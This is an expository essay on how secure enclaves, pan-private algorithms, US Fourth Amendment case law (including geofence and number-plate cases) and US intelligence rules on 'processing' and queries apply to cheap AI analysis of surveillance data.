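Not storing data is a better defence against such an order than promising to delete it later, but it has not always worked in American courts. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered the file-sharing search site TorrentSpy to preserve and hand over visitor data that existed only in its servers' working memory (RAM). The court treated RAM as storage, much as the Australian tribunal did in the Bunnings case.

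### How a stateless service works

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing are designed so that the operator cannot keep data, or at least cannot do so secretly. They handle jobs that are too big for a phone, such as summarising a long list of unread messages. All three rely on secure enclaves, which are sealed-off parts of a computer. The hardware blocks access from the rest of the machine, including its administrators, and in many designs it encrypts the enclave's memory. In outline, a request goes like this:

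1. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a digest of the software it has loaded. A digest is a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. The processor signs the digest with a key built into the chip. This step is called remote attestation.
3. The phone checks the signature and looks for proof that the digest is on a public list of released software.
4. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the message so that only that enclave can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

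Attestation proves only which software is running. Someone still has to examine what that software does, so the companies publish programs for researchers to inspect.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper updated in October 2026, covers many of the places in the table above. The main program has no database and does not keep the conversation between requests, so the phone has to resend all of it each time. Meta has turned off persistent caching. Log messages can leave the enclave only if they match approved patterns, which are part of the software that the digest covers. Some models in the enclave classify what users send, and Meta hides how much traffic these models receive so that its staff cannot guess the results. This shows that a company can check single messages without retention, but cannot run checks that compare messages over weeks.

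Apple's original rule was that its servers must not keep personal data after answering, ["including via logging or for debugging"](Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*).

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company began in 2026 to run some requests in Google's data centres, on Nvidia and Intel chips, while keeping that rule. Apple still controls the software, and its devices accept only software it has approved. It promises to publish all the programs and maintains a ledger of every Google machine in the system, although it planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview. Google's own service uses Google's own AI chips. Google says the service runs only attested software on its trusted machines and that administrators cannot get into it.

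These designs would make an order like Judge Wang's harder to carry out quietly. OpenAI could comply by no longer deleting data, but Meta would have to write new software that saves messages and add the software's digest to a list that Cloudflare, an outside company, maintains. Researchers could then inspect the new version. The protection is incomplete because Meta also writes WhatsApp, the app that does the checking.

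### Audits and physical attacks

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing before its launch. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one, the enclave loaded some settings after the processor had computed the digest. An insider at Meta could have used those settings to run code that copied every message, and phones would still have accepted the enclave as genuine. In another, an attacker who broke into an enclave once could have reused its attestation indefinitely to impersonate it.

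Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly before launch, and left eight minor ones unfixed. The auditors had inside access that few outsiders would get. They concluded that the approach can work, and blamed the flaws on how Meta had built the system.

Google's service also had an outside review, in which the security firm NCC Group found a timing leak in the relay that hides users' internet addresses and three problems with attestation, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google considered the leak low-risk because so many people use the system at once. NCC Group (2025) noted that it reviewed some components only in part.

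Other researchers attacked the hardware. Two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, use a device that sits between a computer's memory modules and their sockets. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to how the processor encrypts the enclave's memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, which an attacker can use to extract secrets. If the secret is the key that signs attestations, the attacker could pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave. A full fix requires new processor hardware.

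Both attacks require physical access to the machine, so a remote hacker could not carry them out, but an insider could. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), which describes an earlier attack of this type, names cloud companies' employees and IT administrators as people who could carry it out. Guards at a data centre keep strangers out, but they work for the operator. If a police force ran the enclave in its own building, the hardware would offer the public little protection against the force.

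### Pan-privacy

Enclaves are designed to keep intruders out of a computer's memory. In *Pan-private Algorithms* (2010), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a different approach, called pan-privacy. They assumed that someone would eventually see the memory, for example through a subpoena, and designed algorithms that keep almost nothing there about any one person.

The idea extends differential privacy, a standard under which the result of an analysis is almost equally likely whether or not any particular person is in the data. Take two streams of data, *S* and *S′*, that differ only in one person's appearances. Let *I* be the algorithm's internal state at a single moment of the intruder's choosing, and *O* its final output. The algorithm is ε-pan-private if, for every set *T* of possible pairs,

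Pr[(*I*, *O*) ∈ *T* | *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[(*I*, *O*) ∈ *T* | *S′*].

When ε is small, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the intruder can hardly tell whether the person was there. Some later papers use a weaker version in which the streams differ in only one event.

Suppose the city wants to know how many of 10,000 registered travel cards passed through the station this week. The system keeps one bit for each card instead of a list of the cards that passed. It first sets each bit by tossing a fair coin. Whenever a card passes, the system replaces that card's bit with a 1 with 60% probability or a 0 with 40% probability. The bit is equally likely to be 1 whether the card passed once or 20 times.

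If 3,000 cards passed, the city should find about 0.6 × 3,000 + 0.5 × 7,000 = 5,300 ones at the end of the week. It subtracts the 5,000 it would expect if nobody had come, divides by 0.1, and gets 3,000. Before publishing the total, the city adds a little more random noise, because the exact total combined with the bits could reveal something.

Suppose a thief steals the bits on Wednesday and looks up a woman's card. If the thief had thought there was a 30% chance that she had been at the station, a 1 raises that to 34% and a 0 lowers it to 26%. In the formula, the bits alone correspond to an ε of about 0.22.

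The method is less accurate than a list, which would give the exact number. Its typical error is about 500 cards, or 17% of the true number. The percentage error shrinks as the numbers grow. With a million cards, of which 300,000 passed, the typical error would be about 5,000, or less than 2%. The city could not use the method to tell whether 50 people came or none.

The guarantee also holds only if an intruder sees the bits once. A bit changes only when its card passes, so a thief who sees the bits on both Wednesday and Friday can be sure that any card whose bit has changed was there in between. If the city knows that someone has seen the bits, as it would with a subpoena, it can randomise them again, according to *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023). *Pan-Private Uniformity Testing* (2019) also assumes that nobody can look between a card's arrival and the update of its bit,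 but an operator can read the cards as they arrive.

Pan-privacy works for counts and averages, but not for the outputs police mostly want, such as watchlists, summaries of someone's messages or alerts about a plotter, because its definition rules out any output that depends heavily on one person.

### What the operator asks for

WhatsApp users' phones check the enclave, and users can decline to use the feature. The passengers on the platform have neither protection. The city owns the microphone, so it would be checking its own enclave. A regulator could check it instead, using published software. That would give the public better evidence of deletion than Cadillac Fairview's shoppers had, and so stronger protection against later misuse.

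These checks would not stop the city from changing what it asks the AI to do. If the instruction were to name everyone who criticises the mayor, the enclave could still wipe each conversation, log nothing and pass every check, because the list of names is the answer it is supposed to send. Even WhatsApp's system sends some content out of the enclave by design. When the AI needs a web search, it sends an unencrypted query of up to 100 characters, without the user's identity.

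Attestation could cover a model's instructions as well as the software. Meta already records digests of its system prompts, the standing instructions to its models, but keeps the prompts private, so an outsider can tell that an instruction has changed without learning its content. A police force could show its instruction to a judge, who could then confirm that the enclave was running only that instruction. This would work well for a fixed list of wanted number plates. An instruction to "report threats" would be much harder to approve, because the judge would know the exact words but not which conversations the model would pick out.

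## American rulings on when observation becomes a search

An American judge would see the instruction to the station's model only if running that model counted as a search. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has widened the definition of a search several times, usually because a new device made it easy to learn something that used to take great effort. The Court has not ruled on software that analyses public video, so lower courts rely on cases about phones, cars and houses.

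### Phone booths, roads and houses

*Katz* ended the idea that officers had to enter someone's property to conduct a search. The agents at the phone booth obtained only 18 minutes of recordings, but the Court held that they had needed a warrant. Justice John Marshall Harlan set out the expectation test in a concurring opinion. The majority added that the Fourth Amendment does not protect what people knowingly show to the public, a limit police have relied on ever since.

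In *Knotts* (1983) the Court applied that limit to travel. It held that officers who used a beeper to follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin had not conducted a search, because a driver on a public road shows anyone who looks where he is going. The defendant warned that this reasoning would allow round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen. The justices answered that "different constitutional principles" might apply if such dragnets ever occurred. A year later, in *Karo*, they held that using a beeper to find out whether something was inside a house was a search.

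The *Kyllo* majority later held that it did not matter how much the thermal imager had revealed about the house. By the same reasoning, an officer who opens a front door an inch and sees only a rug has still conducted a search. By 2001, then, the Fourth Amendment protected every detail inside a home but almost nothing on a public road.

*Jones* unsettled this in 2012, when five justices, in two concurring opinions, thought that long-term GPS tracking invades privacy even if nobody touches the car. Justice Alito accepted short-term tracking on public streets but thought four weeks was surely too long, and he did not say where the line fell in between.

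### Adding up lawful observations

A federal appeals court in Washington had already ruled on the same tracking in *Maynard* (2010). Judge Douglas Ginsburg reasoned that strangers might see any one of a man's trips, but nobody sees a month of them, and together they reveal things that no single trip does. A woman's visit to a gynaecologist reveals little, but if she goes to a baby shop a few weeks later, an observer can guess that she is pregnant. Under this reasoning, known as the mosaic theory, observations that are each lawful can together amount to a search.

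This doctrine comes closer than any other in American law to describing what a model does with street video. A detective would have had to read the log of one suspect's car to make Ginsburg's inference, but the city's model could make it about every woman who walks past the clinic.

In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), law professor Orin Kerr urged judges to reject the mosaic theory. Judges normally ask whether each step an officer took was a search. Under the mosaic theory, they have to ask whether the steps together were a search, and Kerr doubted that they could do so consistently. They would have to decide how long surveillance could last before it became a search, and whether three days of GPS tracking and two days of camera footage count as five. Officers would also struggle to know in advance when they needed a warrant. If the surveillance became a search on day ten,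 judges would have to decide whether the first nine days had become illegal too, and which evidence to exclude.

Better models make a threshold harder to set. A limit in days relies on officers learning at a fairly steady rate, but a model with a good map and a list of businesses may infer more from one afternoon of tracking than a detective would from two weeks. Supporters of the theory can reply that judges already apply vague limits, such as how long officers may hold a driver at the roadside. Rejecting the theory outright would also let police follow anyone on public streets indefinitely, as long as they never touched the car.

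### Carpenter and records held by companies

Police investigating a string of Radio Shack robberies used a court order, which required less evidence than a warrant, to get records from Timothy Carpenter's wireless carriers showing where his phone had been. Two cases from the 1970s seemed to allow this. In *Miller* the Supreme Court had held that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank's records, and in *Smith* it had held the same for the phone numbers people dial. Under this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, people who give information to a company take the risk that the company will pass it to the government.

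In *Carpenter* (2018) the Court held, five to four, that the doctrine did not cover the phone's location history. One carrier had supplied 127 days of records, averaging 101 locations a day. A phone goes where its owner goes, including into homes and doctors' offices, and it reports its position whether or not the owner wants it to. The majority also stressed that police could trace a person's past movements without having chosen a suspect beforehand, because the carriers had in effect already followed everyone.

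The Fourth Amendment does not stop a carrier from keeping location records, but after *Carpenter* the police normally need a warrant to access them. The majority held that accessing seven days of records was a search, but did not decide whether the same was true for shorter periods. It also declined to rule on requests for data on every phone near one mast, and said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras.

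### Two hours of location data in Chatrie

At about 4:50 pm on 20 May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and security footage showed that he had come from the corner of a church next door, apparently talking on a phone, but the police learned nothing else. On 14 June they applied for a geofence warrant, asking Google which phones had been inside a circle with a 150-metre radius around the credit union.

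Google could answer because it ran a service called Location History, which more than 500 million people had switched on, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion. The service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The Midlothian warrant followed a three-step procedure that Google had worked out with law enforcement.

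| Step | What Google gave the police | Phone users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions inside the circle from 4:20 to 5:20 pm, without names | 19 |
| 2 | Positions anywhere from 3:50 to 5:50 pm, without names | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | 3 |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it. He asked the trial judge to exclude the location data. The judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence, because officers may generally use what they find when they rely in good faith on a warrant that later proves defective. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, then split seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

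On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that there had been a search. The government argued that two hours of location data reveal little about anyone's life. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, replied that a single trip to an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer can be private, and that a geofence lets officers choose such a place and see who was there. Even a small intrusion can be a search under the Fourth Amendment, as with the glimpse of a rug used as an example in *Kyllo* and the 18 minutes of recorded calls in *Katz*.

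Her argument most relevant to cheap analysis concerned the database behind the request. Officers who can pick any two hours from a record of everything have what she called "a virtual panopticon". Limiting a request to a short period does not reduce that power, because the police choose the hours with hindsight.

Kagan also thought a grace period unworkable. She asked whether police who could get six hours of data without a warrant could request 6 am to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 pm. Kerr had long made a similar complaint about the mosaic theory, and the *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) urged the justices not to rely on the short duration. But he supported the government, arguing that Chatrie had chosen to turn Location History on. The Court avoided having to set a time threshold for phone location records by protecting them from the first minute. The threshold problem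 remains for observation in public, where *Knotts* still applies.

Kagan also rejected the argument about choice. Google prompted users repeatedly, told some that their devices would not work correctly without the service, and did not explain in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record them. Almost everything people do on a smartphone involves agreeing to something, so a rule based on consent would protect little.

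Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He would drop the expectation test and ask whether the data belonged to Chatrie. Gorsuch thought it did, because Chatrie could edit, export and delete it, and he compared it to a diary left with someone else.

### The dissent and the unanswered half of the case

Justice Alito, whose opinion in *Jones* had inspired much of this case law, dissented. He accepted that *Carpenter* protected a long and comprehensive record, but thought a record of two hours around a credit union was neither long nor comprehensive. He also argued that Chatrie had volunteered the data and that most Google users managed without the service. He thought the majority had abandoned every limit that made *Carpenter* narrow. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with him that there had been no search. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part arguing that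 the Court should not have decided the case.

The ruling may have little effect on geofence warrants to Google, which moved Location History onto users' own devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer them. The ruling will probably not help Chatrie either, because the good-faith rule will almost certainly keep the evidence admissible, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). But the article also points out that many other apps, such as the Starbucks app, collect location data, and that police who want that data will now normally need a valid warrant.

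The justices did not decide what makes such a warrant valid. They sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to determine whether the police had shown probable cause and described the search specifically enough at each of the three steps. Steps two and three look the most vulnerable, because the warrant gave no criteria for how officers would "attempt to narrow down" the list. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have found both steps unconstitutional. She noted that the officers had first asked for further data on all 19 phones and shortened the list only because Google insisted. Even the shorter list exposed three people's trips to places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

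In October the Fourth Circuit scheduled argument, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026). A former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have asked the court to find the warrant too broad, Law360 reports in *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. The court had apparently not ruled by 2 December, when Reason published *The Fourth Circuit Returns to Chatrie* (2026). According to that article's title, the court's focus this time is the warrant.

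The Fourth Circuit may also have to consider the people outside the geofence. To find 19 phones, Google had to run the request against a database covering hundreds of millions of users. Largely for this reason, the Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that a geofence warrant amounted to a general warrant. Kerr disagrees and argues that a warrant can be specific if its limits in time and space are narrow enough.

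The German judges in the number-plate case would say the check interfered with every user's rights. Kagan treated the officers' access to the data as the search, which suggests that the people Google never reported were not searched. Gorsuch thought the search of Chatrie began when the government made Google look through his records at step one. On that view, Google seems to have searched everyone else's records too.

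The same issue arises when police search by words instead of places. In September 2025 federal investigators knew that a suspect had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met the Star Trek character Q. According to the Congressional Research Service, they obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify who sent that prompt. An exact sentence on a known date is about as specific as such a request can be. A warrant for everyone whose chats suggest an interest in children would be far less specific, but a model could carry it out just as easily.

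### Buying the records

In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, police compelled a company to hand over data. Government agencies also buy location data from brokers, and no court has settled whether that requires a warrant.

Lawyers can find support in Kagan's opinion for either view of whether the ruling covers data that an agency buys. At the start she writes that police intrude on a person's privacy "when they demand the information", and an agency that buys a data set does not demand it. Her later statement of the holding refers to police who "access" the data, which a buyer also does. She adds that ordinary phone use does not amount to sharing private information that companies can then freely pass on to the government. That reasoning seems to cover a sale as well as a court order.

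The government's best reply is that the Fourth Amendment does not bind the seller, and that officers may generally accept or buy what any other customer can. If so, *Chatrie* protects people much less in practice. Google has stopped holding the location data on its servers, but an agency could pay a broker for similar records of the same street and use a cheap model to sort them by home address.

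### Aircraft and number-plate cameras

*Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) is the appellate case closest to that of a city with a thousand cameras. In 2020 a contractor flew planes over Baltimore that photographed about 90% of the city once a second in daylight. Each person appeared as a single pixel. When a crime occurred, analysts tracked the pixels to and from the scene, and police could match them with street camera footage and number-plate reader records.

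The Fourth Circuit ruled by eight votes to seven that the programme violated the Fourth Amendment. The city argued that a person could not be identified from a pixel. The majority answered that police could deduce who someone was from where they went, for instance by seeing which house they left in the morning. Like Scalia in *Kyllo*, the majority counted inferences from crude data as part of the intrusion. It also relied on the 45 days of stored images, which let police trace people's past movements, as in *Carpenter*.

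The Congressional Research Service found in May 2026 that federal courts had generally rejected challenges to number-plate cameras. Some judges reasoned that drivers display their plates in plain view. Others found that searches of the stored records revealed less than the phone location data in Carpenter. A camera records a car only when it passes, so a network with few cameras leaves long gaps in the record of a car's movements.

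More cameras leave shorter gaps between sightings of a car. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), Massachusetts's highest court allowed police to use records from four cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod, but said that enough cameras in enough places would invade a driver's privacy. No judge has said how many would be enough. AI can shorten the gaps without new cameras, because software can recognise a dented door or a roof rack in footage from ordinary street cameras that didn't capture the plate.

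*Chatrie*, decided after these federal rulings, means police can no longer assume that a brief look at a large location database falls outside the Fourth Amendment. But Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because people carry phones indoors, whereas number-plate cameras record only the road. A lower court could rely on either point without contradicting her.

The law on live analysis of public video is even less settled. If the city's software follows one man from camera to camera for an hour, the police have a good argument from *Knotts* that this is not a search, but after four weeks he has a good argument from the *Jones* concurrences that it is. If the software follows everybody all day and stores the routes, the system resembles Baltimore's, with much sharper pictures. Deleting each route at once would probably help the city in court, as it did in Cardiff, because the system would lack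 the stored past that troubled the judges in *Carpenter* and in Baltimore. According to the Congressional Research Service, an appeals court that allowed footage from a pole camera warned that the answer might change if police combined it with face recognition, automated tracking or AI.

### A model that reports only crimes

The city might instead compare its model to a drug dog. In *Place* (1983) the Supreme Court said that a dog sniffing a traveller's suitcase is not a search, because the sniff reveals only whether the case contains drugs. It extended this to a chemical test that showed only whether a powder was cocaine in *Jacobsen* (1984), and to a dog led around a car during a traffic stop in *Caballes* (2005). The Court reasoned that nobody has a legitimate interest in possessing contraband, so a test that reveals only contraband does not invade legitimate privacy. The *Caballes* majority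 distinguished *Kyllo*, where the thermal imager could also detect lawful activity in the home.

A model that reads every message and reports only crimes resembles a police dog sniffing a suitcase. The dog smells the clothes inside too, but its handler never learns about them. If the test is what the officer learns, the amount of innocent material the model processes should not matter either.

An officer can also get a language model to report who attended a union meeting by changing one sentence of its instructions, which is impossible with a drug-sniffing dog. On the reasoning in *Kyllo* and *Caballes*, the model therefore looks more like the thermal imager than the dog. The city could lock the instructions inside a secure enclave and let a judge check them. But a judge who has to approve them beforehand is doing much of what a judge does when issuing a warrant, and the point of the dog-sniff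 exception is that police need no approval.

Evidence of most crimes also differs from contraband. Cocaine is illegal to possess in almost any circumstances, but the sentence "I'll kill him" may be a threat, a joke or a line from a play, so a model that reports it may be passing on lawful speech. The best candidate for the exception is software that compares a file's digest with digests of known child sexual abuse images, because it checks only for a match and possessing those images is illegal.

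Mistakes also matter more. Justice David Souter objected in *Caballes* that dogs err, citing tests in which they gave false alerts 12.5% to 60% of the time. Suppose one car in a hundred contains drugs, and a dog detects 90% of them with a false-alert rate of 12.5%. Only about 7% of its alerts would be right, and the rest would lead officers to open the boots of cars with no drugs in them. The model in the earlier example falsely flagged some 300,000 people. Checking those alerts would mean reading innocent people's messages, which the exception does not cover.

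The exception would also not cover how police got the data. In *Place*, the smell had already escaped from the suitcase into a public area. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the Court held that police conducted a search when they took a dog to a front porch, because nobody had invited them there for that purpose. To run a model on private messages, police must first intercept them or obtain them from a company, and since *Katz* an interception has been a search no matter how little the agents hear. A federal judge in New York has also treated querying messages that intelligence agencies had already collected as a separate Fourth Amendment event.

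## How American intelligence rules treat automated analysis

The New York ruling concerned Section 702, a law that lets American intelligence agencies read foreigners' messages with the help of American companies. These agencies have long gathered more than their staff can read, so their lawyers had to decide early whether reading by a machine counts under the rules. Their answers depend on how the rules define "collection", "processing" and "query". "Collection" and "query" have narrower meanings in the rules than in ordinary speech.

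### Section 702 and Executive Order 12333

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government compel American phone, internet and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners whom it reasonably believes to be abroad. Analysts choose a target and enter selectors, such as the target's email address or phone number. They may not target a "U.S. person", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and some American companies and associations. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the programme for up to a year at a time but does not approve individual targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. The National Security Agency (NSA) had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence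 Surveillance*.

When a target emails an American, the agency also gets the American's replies. Officials call this incidental collection, and the NSA has refused to estimate how many Americans' messages it holds. The rules protect Americans mainly after collection. Agencies must delete most unreviewed information about them after five years, unless a senior official decides in writing that it serves a foreign intelligence need. Reports generally replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and a reader who wants the name must file a request, which the agency records. Anyone searching the raw data needs a foreign intelligence purpose, search terms that are not too broad, and a written reason. An NSA analyst who wants to search for an American by name or address also needs approval from the agency's lawyers.

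Most collection overseas comes under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. The order lets agencies collect in bulk, without a target or a selector, and no court supervises the collection. Each agency has its own rules for protecting Americans, which resemble the Section 702 rules but are generally weaker. The FBI has no specific rules for searching this data for information about Americans.

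Under a programme code-named SOMALGET, the NSA recorded almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. If the country's 400,000 or so people each spent ten minutes a day on calls to one another, they would produce about 33,000 hours of conversation a day, and listening to it all would take more than 4,000 people working eight-hour shifts. At the price given earlier, a third of a cent for an hour of transcribed speech, a cheap model could read the transcripts for about $100 a day, plus the cost of transcription. The 30-day limit used to mean that most calls were deleted before anyone heard them, but a model could read the transcripts of all of them on the day they were made.

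### What "collection" leaves out

The executive order does not define collection, so the agencies' own guidelines do. Feldman, in *The Collection Fallacy* (2026), cites the Defense Department's 2016 manual as typical. Under the manual, information is collected when an intelligence unit receives it. The definition leaves out data that only passes through a computer system, material that an officer views but does not save or use, and data that a unit stores for another agency and may not use for intelligence. The rules on retention, masking and queries apply only to what has been collected.

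This is stricter than the Defense Department's 1982 rules, which counted electronic data as collected only once someone had processed it into intelligible form. An agency could therefore store years of recordings without those recordings counting as collected.

The exception for data that merely passes through a system did little harm when a computer could only route a message or check it against a list. A model can summarise the message as it passes through. The agency would have collected the summary, because it received and kept it, but could argue that it never collected the message. The obvious reply is that a message has not merely passed through a system that analysed it. The definition does not settle the point, and a court is unlikely to settle it because the manual is an internal rule.

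### Scanning the cables

Under Section 702, the NSA gets some messages from companies that store them, such as Google. It gets others from the companies that run the internet's main cables, which is known as upstream collection. Equipment on the cables picks out communications to or from a selector, and to find them it has to check the traffic of many people who have nothing to do with any target.

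AT&T customers challenged this in *Jewel v. NSA*. Government lawyers argued in 2014 that even if the check worked as the customers described, it would be neither a seizure nor a search. They said it would not be a seizure because a copy that exists for a fraction of a second does not interfere with anyone's possession of the message, and it would not be a search because the machine discards non-matches without showing them to anyone. The second argument resembles the one about drug dogs.

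The judge ruled against the customers in 2015 because they had not shown that the NSA had scanned their own messages, and because the case could not go on without exposing state secrets. He did not decide whether the government was right. An appeals court dismissed a similar suit by the Wikimedia Foundation in 2021, also because of state secrets. American courts have therefore never answered the question that Germany's Constitutional Court answered for number plates in 2018.

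Section 702 still limits this scanning, because every selector must belong to a foreign target. The NSA also used to collect messages that only mentioned a target's selector, but it stopped in 2017 after breaking the surveillance court's rules, and Congress banned the practice in 2024. If a woman in Ohio emails a friend in Kansas and neither is a target, the NSA should never receive the message under Section 702, so its models should have no copy to read. Better models do not weaken this limit directly, but they could do so indirectly by helping the NSA pick many more targets, as Just Security warns, since no judge reviews the choices.

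### Processing and queries

In 2023 the NSA changed its procedures to say that "processing" is not a query. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, describes the new definition and the two court opinions that followed. Processing covers any step needed to make raw data intelligible, and any action a machine starts in order to "identify, curate, label, or organize" it. It does not include showing information to a person, or a machine's "affirmative use" of information for investigation, analysis or prevention when no person looks at it.

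The surveillance court approved the change in April 2023. It reasoned that a query, as the statute defines it, uses terms to retrieve information, and that everything from the search term to the result is one act. In its view, privacy is at stake when information about an American comes out of the database or someone uses it, but not when a machine only makes the data searchable.

The court did not say that harm requires a human reader. It gave the example of a program that adds an American to a no-fly list without anyone reading the messages. Running that program would count as a query and need a reason in advance, as an analyst's search does, so the NSA cannot avoid the query rules by automating the analysis.

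One of the systems before the court automatically builds smaller data sets from the NSA's larger pool. The court held that this was not a query, because analysts still had to submit a query to see anything. It noted that the smaller sets were less likely to contain Americans' information. It also found processing reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, because processing intrudes less than human review and helps the government gather intelligence.

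In an April 2024 opinion, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse attributes to Judge Anthony Trenga, the court considered a CIA tool that mines Section 702 data as soon as it arrives. Analysts can choose to use the tool when they submit a query, and it returns only information related to that query. The CIA's rules had no exemption for processing, but the court applied the same reasoning because the tool retrieves nothing until an analyst submits a query.

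The published opinion does not disclose what the tool does. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* suggests that the tool works like a modern search engine, which computes an embedding for every document in advance and compares each question with those embeddings. This is plausible, but it is a guess.

The processing exemption could cover a great deal of automated analysis. Suppose a model read every message in the database and labelled each sender "in debt", "religious" or "organises demonstrations". This looks like labelling, so it seems to need neither a foreign intelligence purpose nor a written reason. The query rules would apply when an analyst asked to see a label, after the model had finished the analysis. One permitted query could then return what once took a team weeks to work out. The published texts do not show whether any agency does this.

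European law would treat the same facts differently, because the EU's Court of Justice regards automated analysis of everyone's traffic data as an interference with fundamental rights. A government would have to justify the labelling before anyone searched for a label.

### Whether a query needs its own justification

American judges also disagree about the query itself. Agron Hasbajrami was arrested in 2011 and pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists. The government told him only later that some of its evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, accepted the incidental collection of Americans' messages. But it held that searching the stored messages for information about an American is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment and must also be reasonable.

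The judges compared the database to a lawfully seized phone, which police generally still need a warrant to search. They also worried about its scale. By 2011 the NSA was already collecting almost 250 million emails a year, too many for anyone to read as they came in, so agents would search them long afterwards for other reasons. If domestic police can search such a store on request, the judges wrote, the programme "begins to look more like a dragnet".

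The Second Circuit sent the case back to the trial court, which ruled in early 2025 that the searches had violated the Fourth Amendment but did not exclude the evidence. That ruling binds no other court. The surveillance court took the opposite view in 2024, holding that a query is not a separate Fourth Amendment event and that the rules on targets, deletion, masking and queries make the programme reasonable as a whole.

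*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* sides with the surveillance court, on the ground that a phone can hold someone's entire life while the Section 702 database holds only what an American wrote to or received from a foreign target. This is a fair answer for someone who once emailed a target about a hotel booking, but it is less convincing for someone who has written to a brother abroad every week for ten years, because a model can piece together most of a life from those messages. The answer does not work for bulk collection under Executive Order 12333, which need not start from a target.

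### Observability as the threshold

The surveillance court did not explain why processing intrudes less than reading. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* offers an explanation, which its author calls human observability. On this view, information inside an automated system affects nobody until something brings it out, so whatever brings it out should get close legal scrutiny. A search result on an analyst's screen brings information out, as does a name on a no-fly list, but an index that only the machine uses does not.

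Some legal scholars and philosophers go further and hold that a computer cannot invade privacy unless a person eventually learns something. The note rejects this stronger version because automated systems already trade shares and remove social media posts without a human decision, and the people affected notice. Its own version depends only on whether the effects can be observed.

An advantage of the theory is that officials can apply it without understanding how a model works, because they need only watch what goes in and what comes out. Kerr, whose work on data searches the note draws on, left AI-based searches out of his own account because nobody can see inside the model, an obstacle that hardly matters on the observability view.

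According to the note, the court's rulings in practice keep AI from running its own searches. Every query needs a reason based on facts, recorded beforehand, and the note doubts that current models could supply one without first looking at the protected data. This doubt is the weakest part of the argument, because a model with access to a case file can easily write "the target's brother handles his payments" before it searches for the brother. Its reasons may be poor, but some analysts also give poor reasons. Keeping models out of this work will require the court or the agencies to forbid it.

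A larger difficulty is that the observability threshold treats all outputs alike. When a model reads two million emails and reports that twelve people fund a group, only that one sentence becomes observable, but it contains far more knowledge than a single email read by an analyst. On the note's own account, observability only decides when legal scrutiny should begin, and judges must still decide what is reasonable. They would have to consider how much the model read to produce the sentence.

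### A question with no name in it

A Just Security article argues that language models weaken the rules on queries, masking and retention without anyone openly breaking them. Its main example is an analyst asking a model who is organising a protest.

Suppose a foreign activist in Berlin is a lawful target because the NSA believes a hostile government pays her. She exchanges emails with a teacher in Ohio, who never uses the word "protest". One of the teacher's emails reads, "The vans can park behind the church from six, and Maria has the banners."

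With older software, an analyst interested in the teacher would have to type her name or address. The analyst would need approval from the NSA's lawyers, and the search would be recorded as a search for an American. A keyword search for "protest" would miss the email. If the analyst instead asks a language model who is organising the demonstration outside the consulate, the system turns the question into an embedding and finds the email about the vans because its meaning is close. The model's answer, based on that email and a few similar ones, is that the teacher is in charge of transport. Nobody typed her name, so the extra checks for Americans never start.

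The ordinary query rules still apply when an analyst asks a model a question that doesn't identify a particular American. The question retrieves raw messages, so the analyst needs a foreign intelligence purpose and must write down a reason. The system keeps the question, so an auditor could read it later, but a count of searches for Americans would not include it. Just Security concludes that a model can evade the limits on reaching particular Americans by reaching all of them. For Section 702, this is slightly too strong, because the purpose rule remains. But the surveillance court found "persistent and widespread" violations of that rule by the FBI, including searches for people arrested at protests and for political donors. Those searches required an agent to enter a term that identified them.

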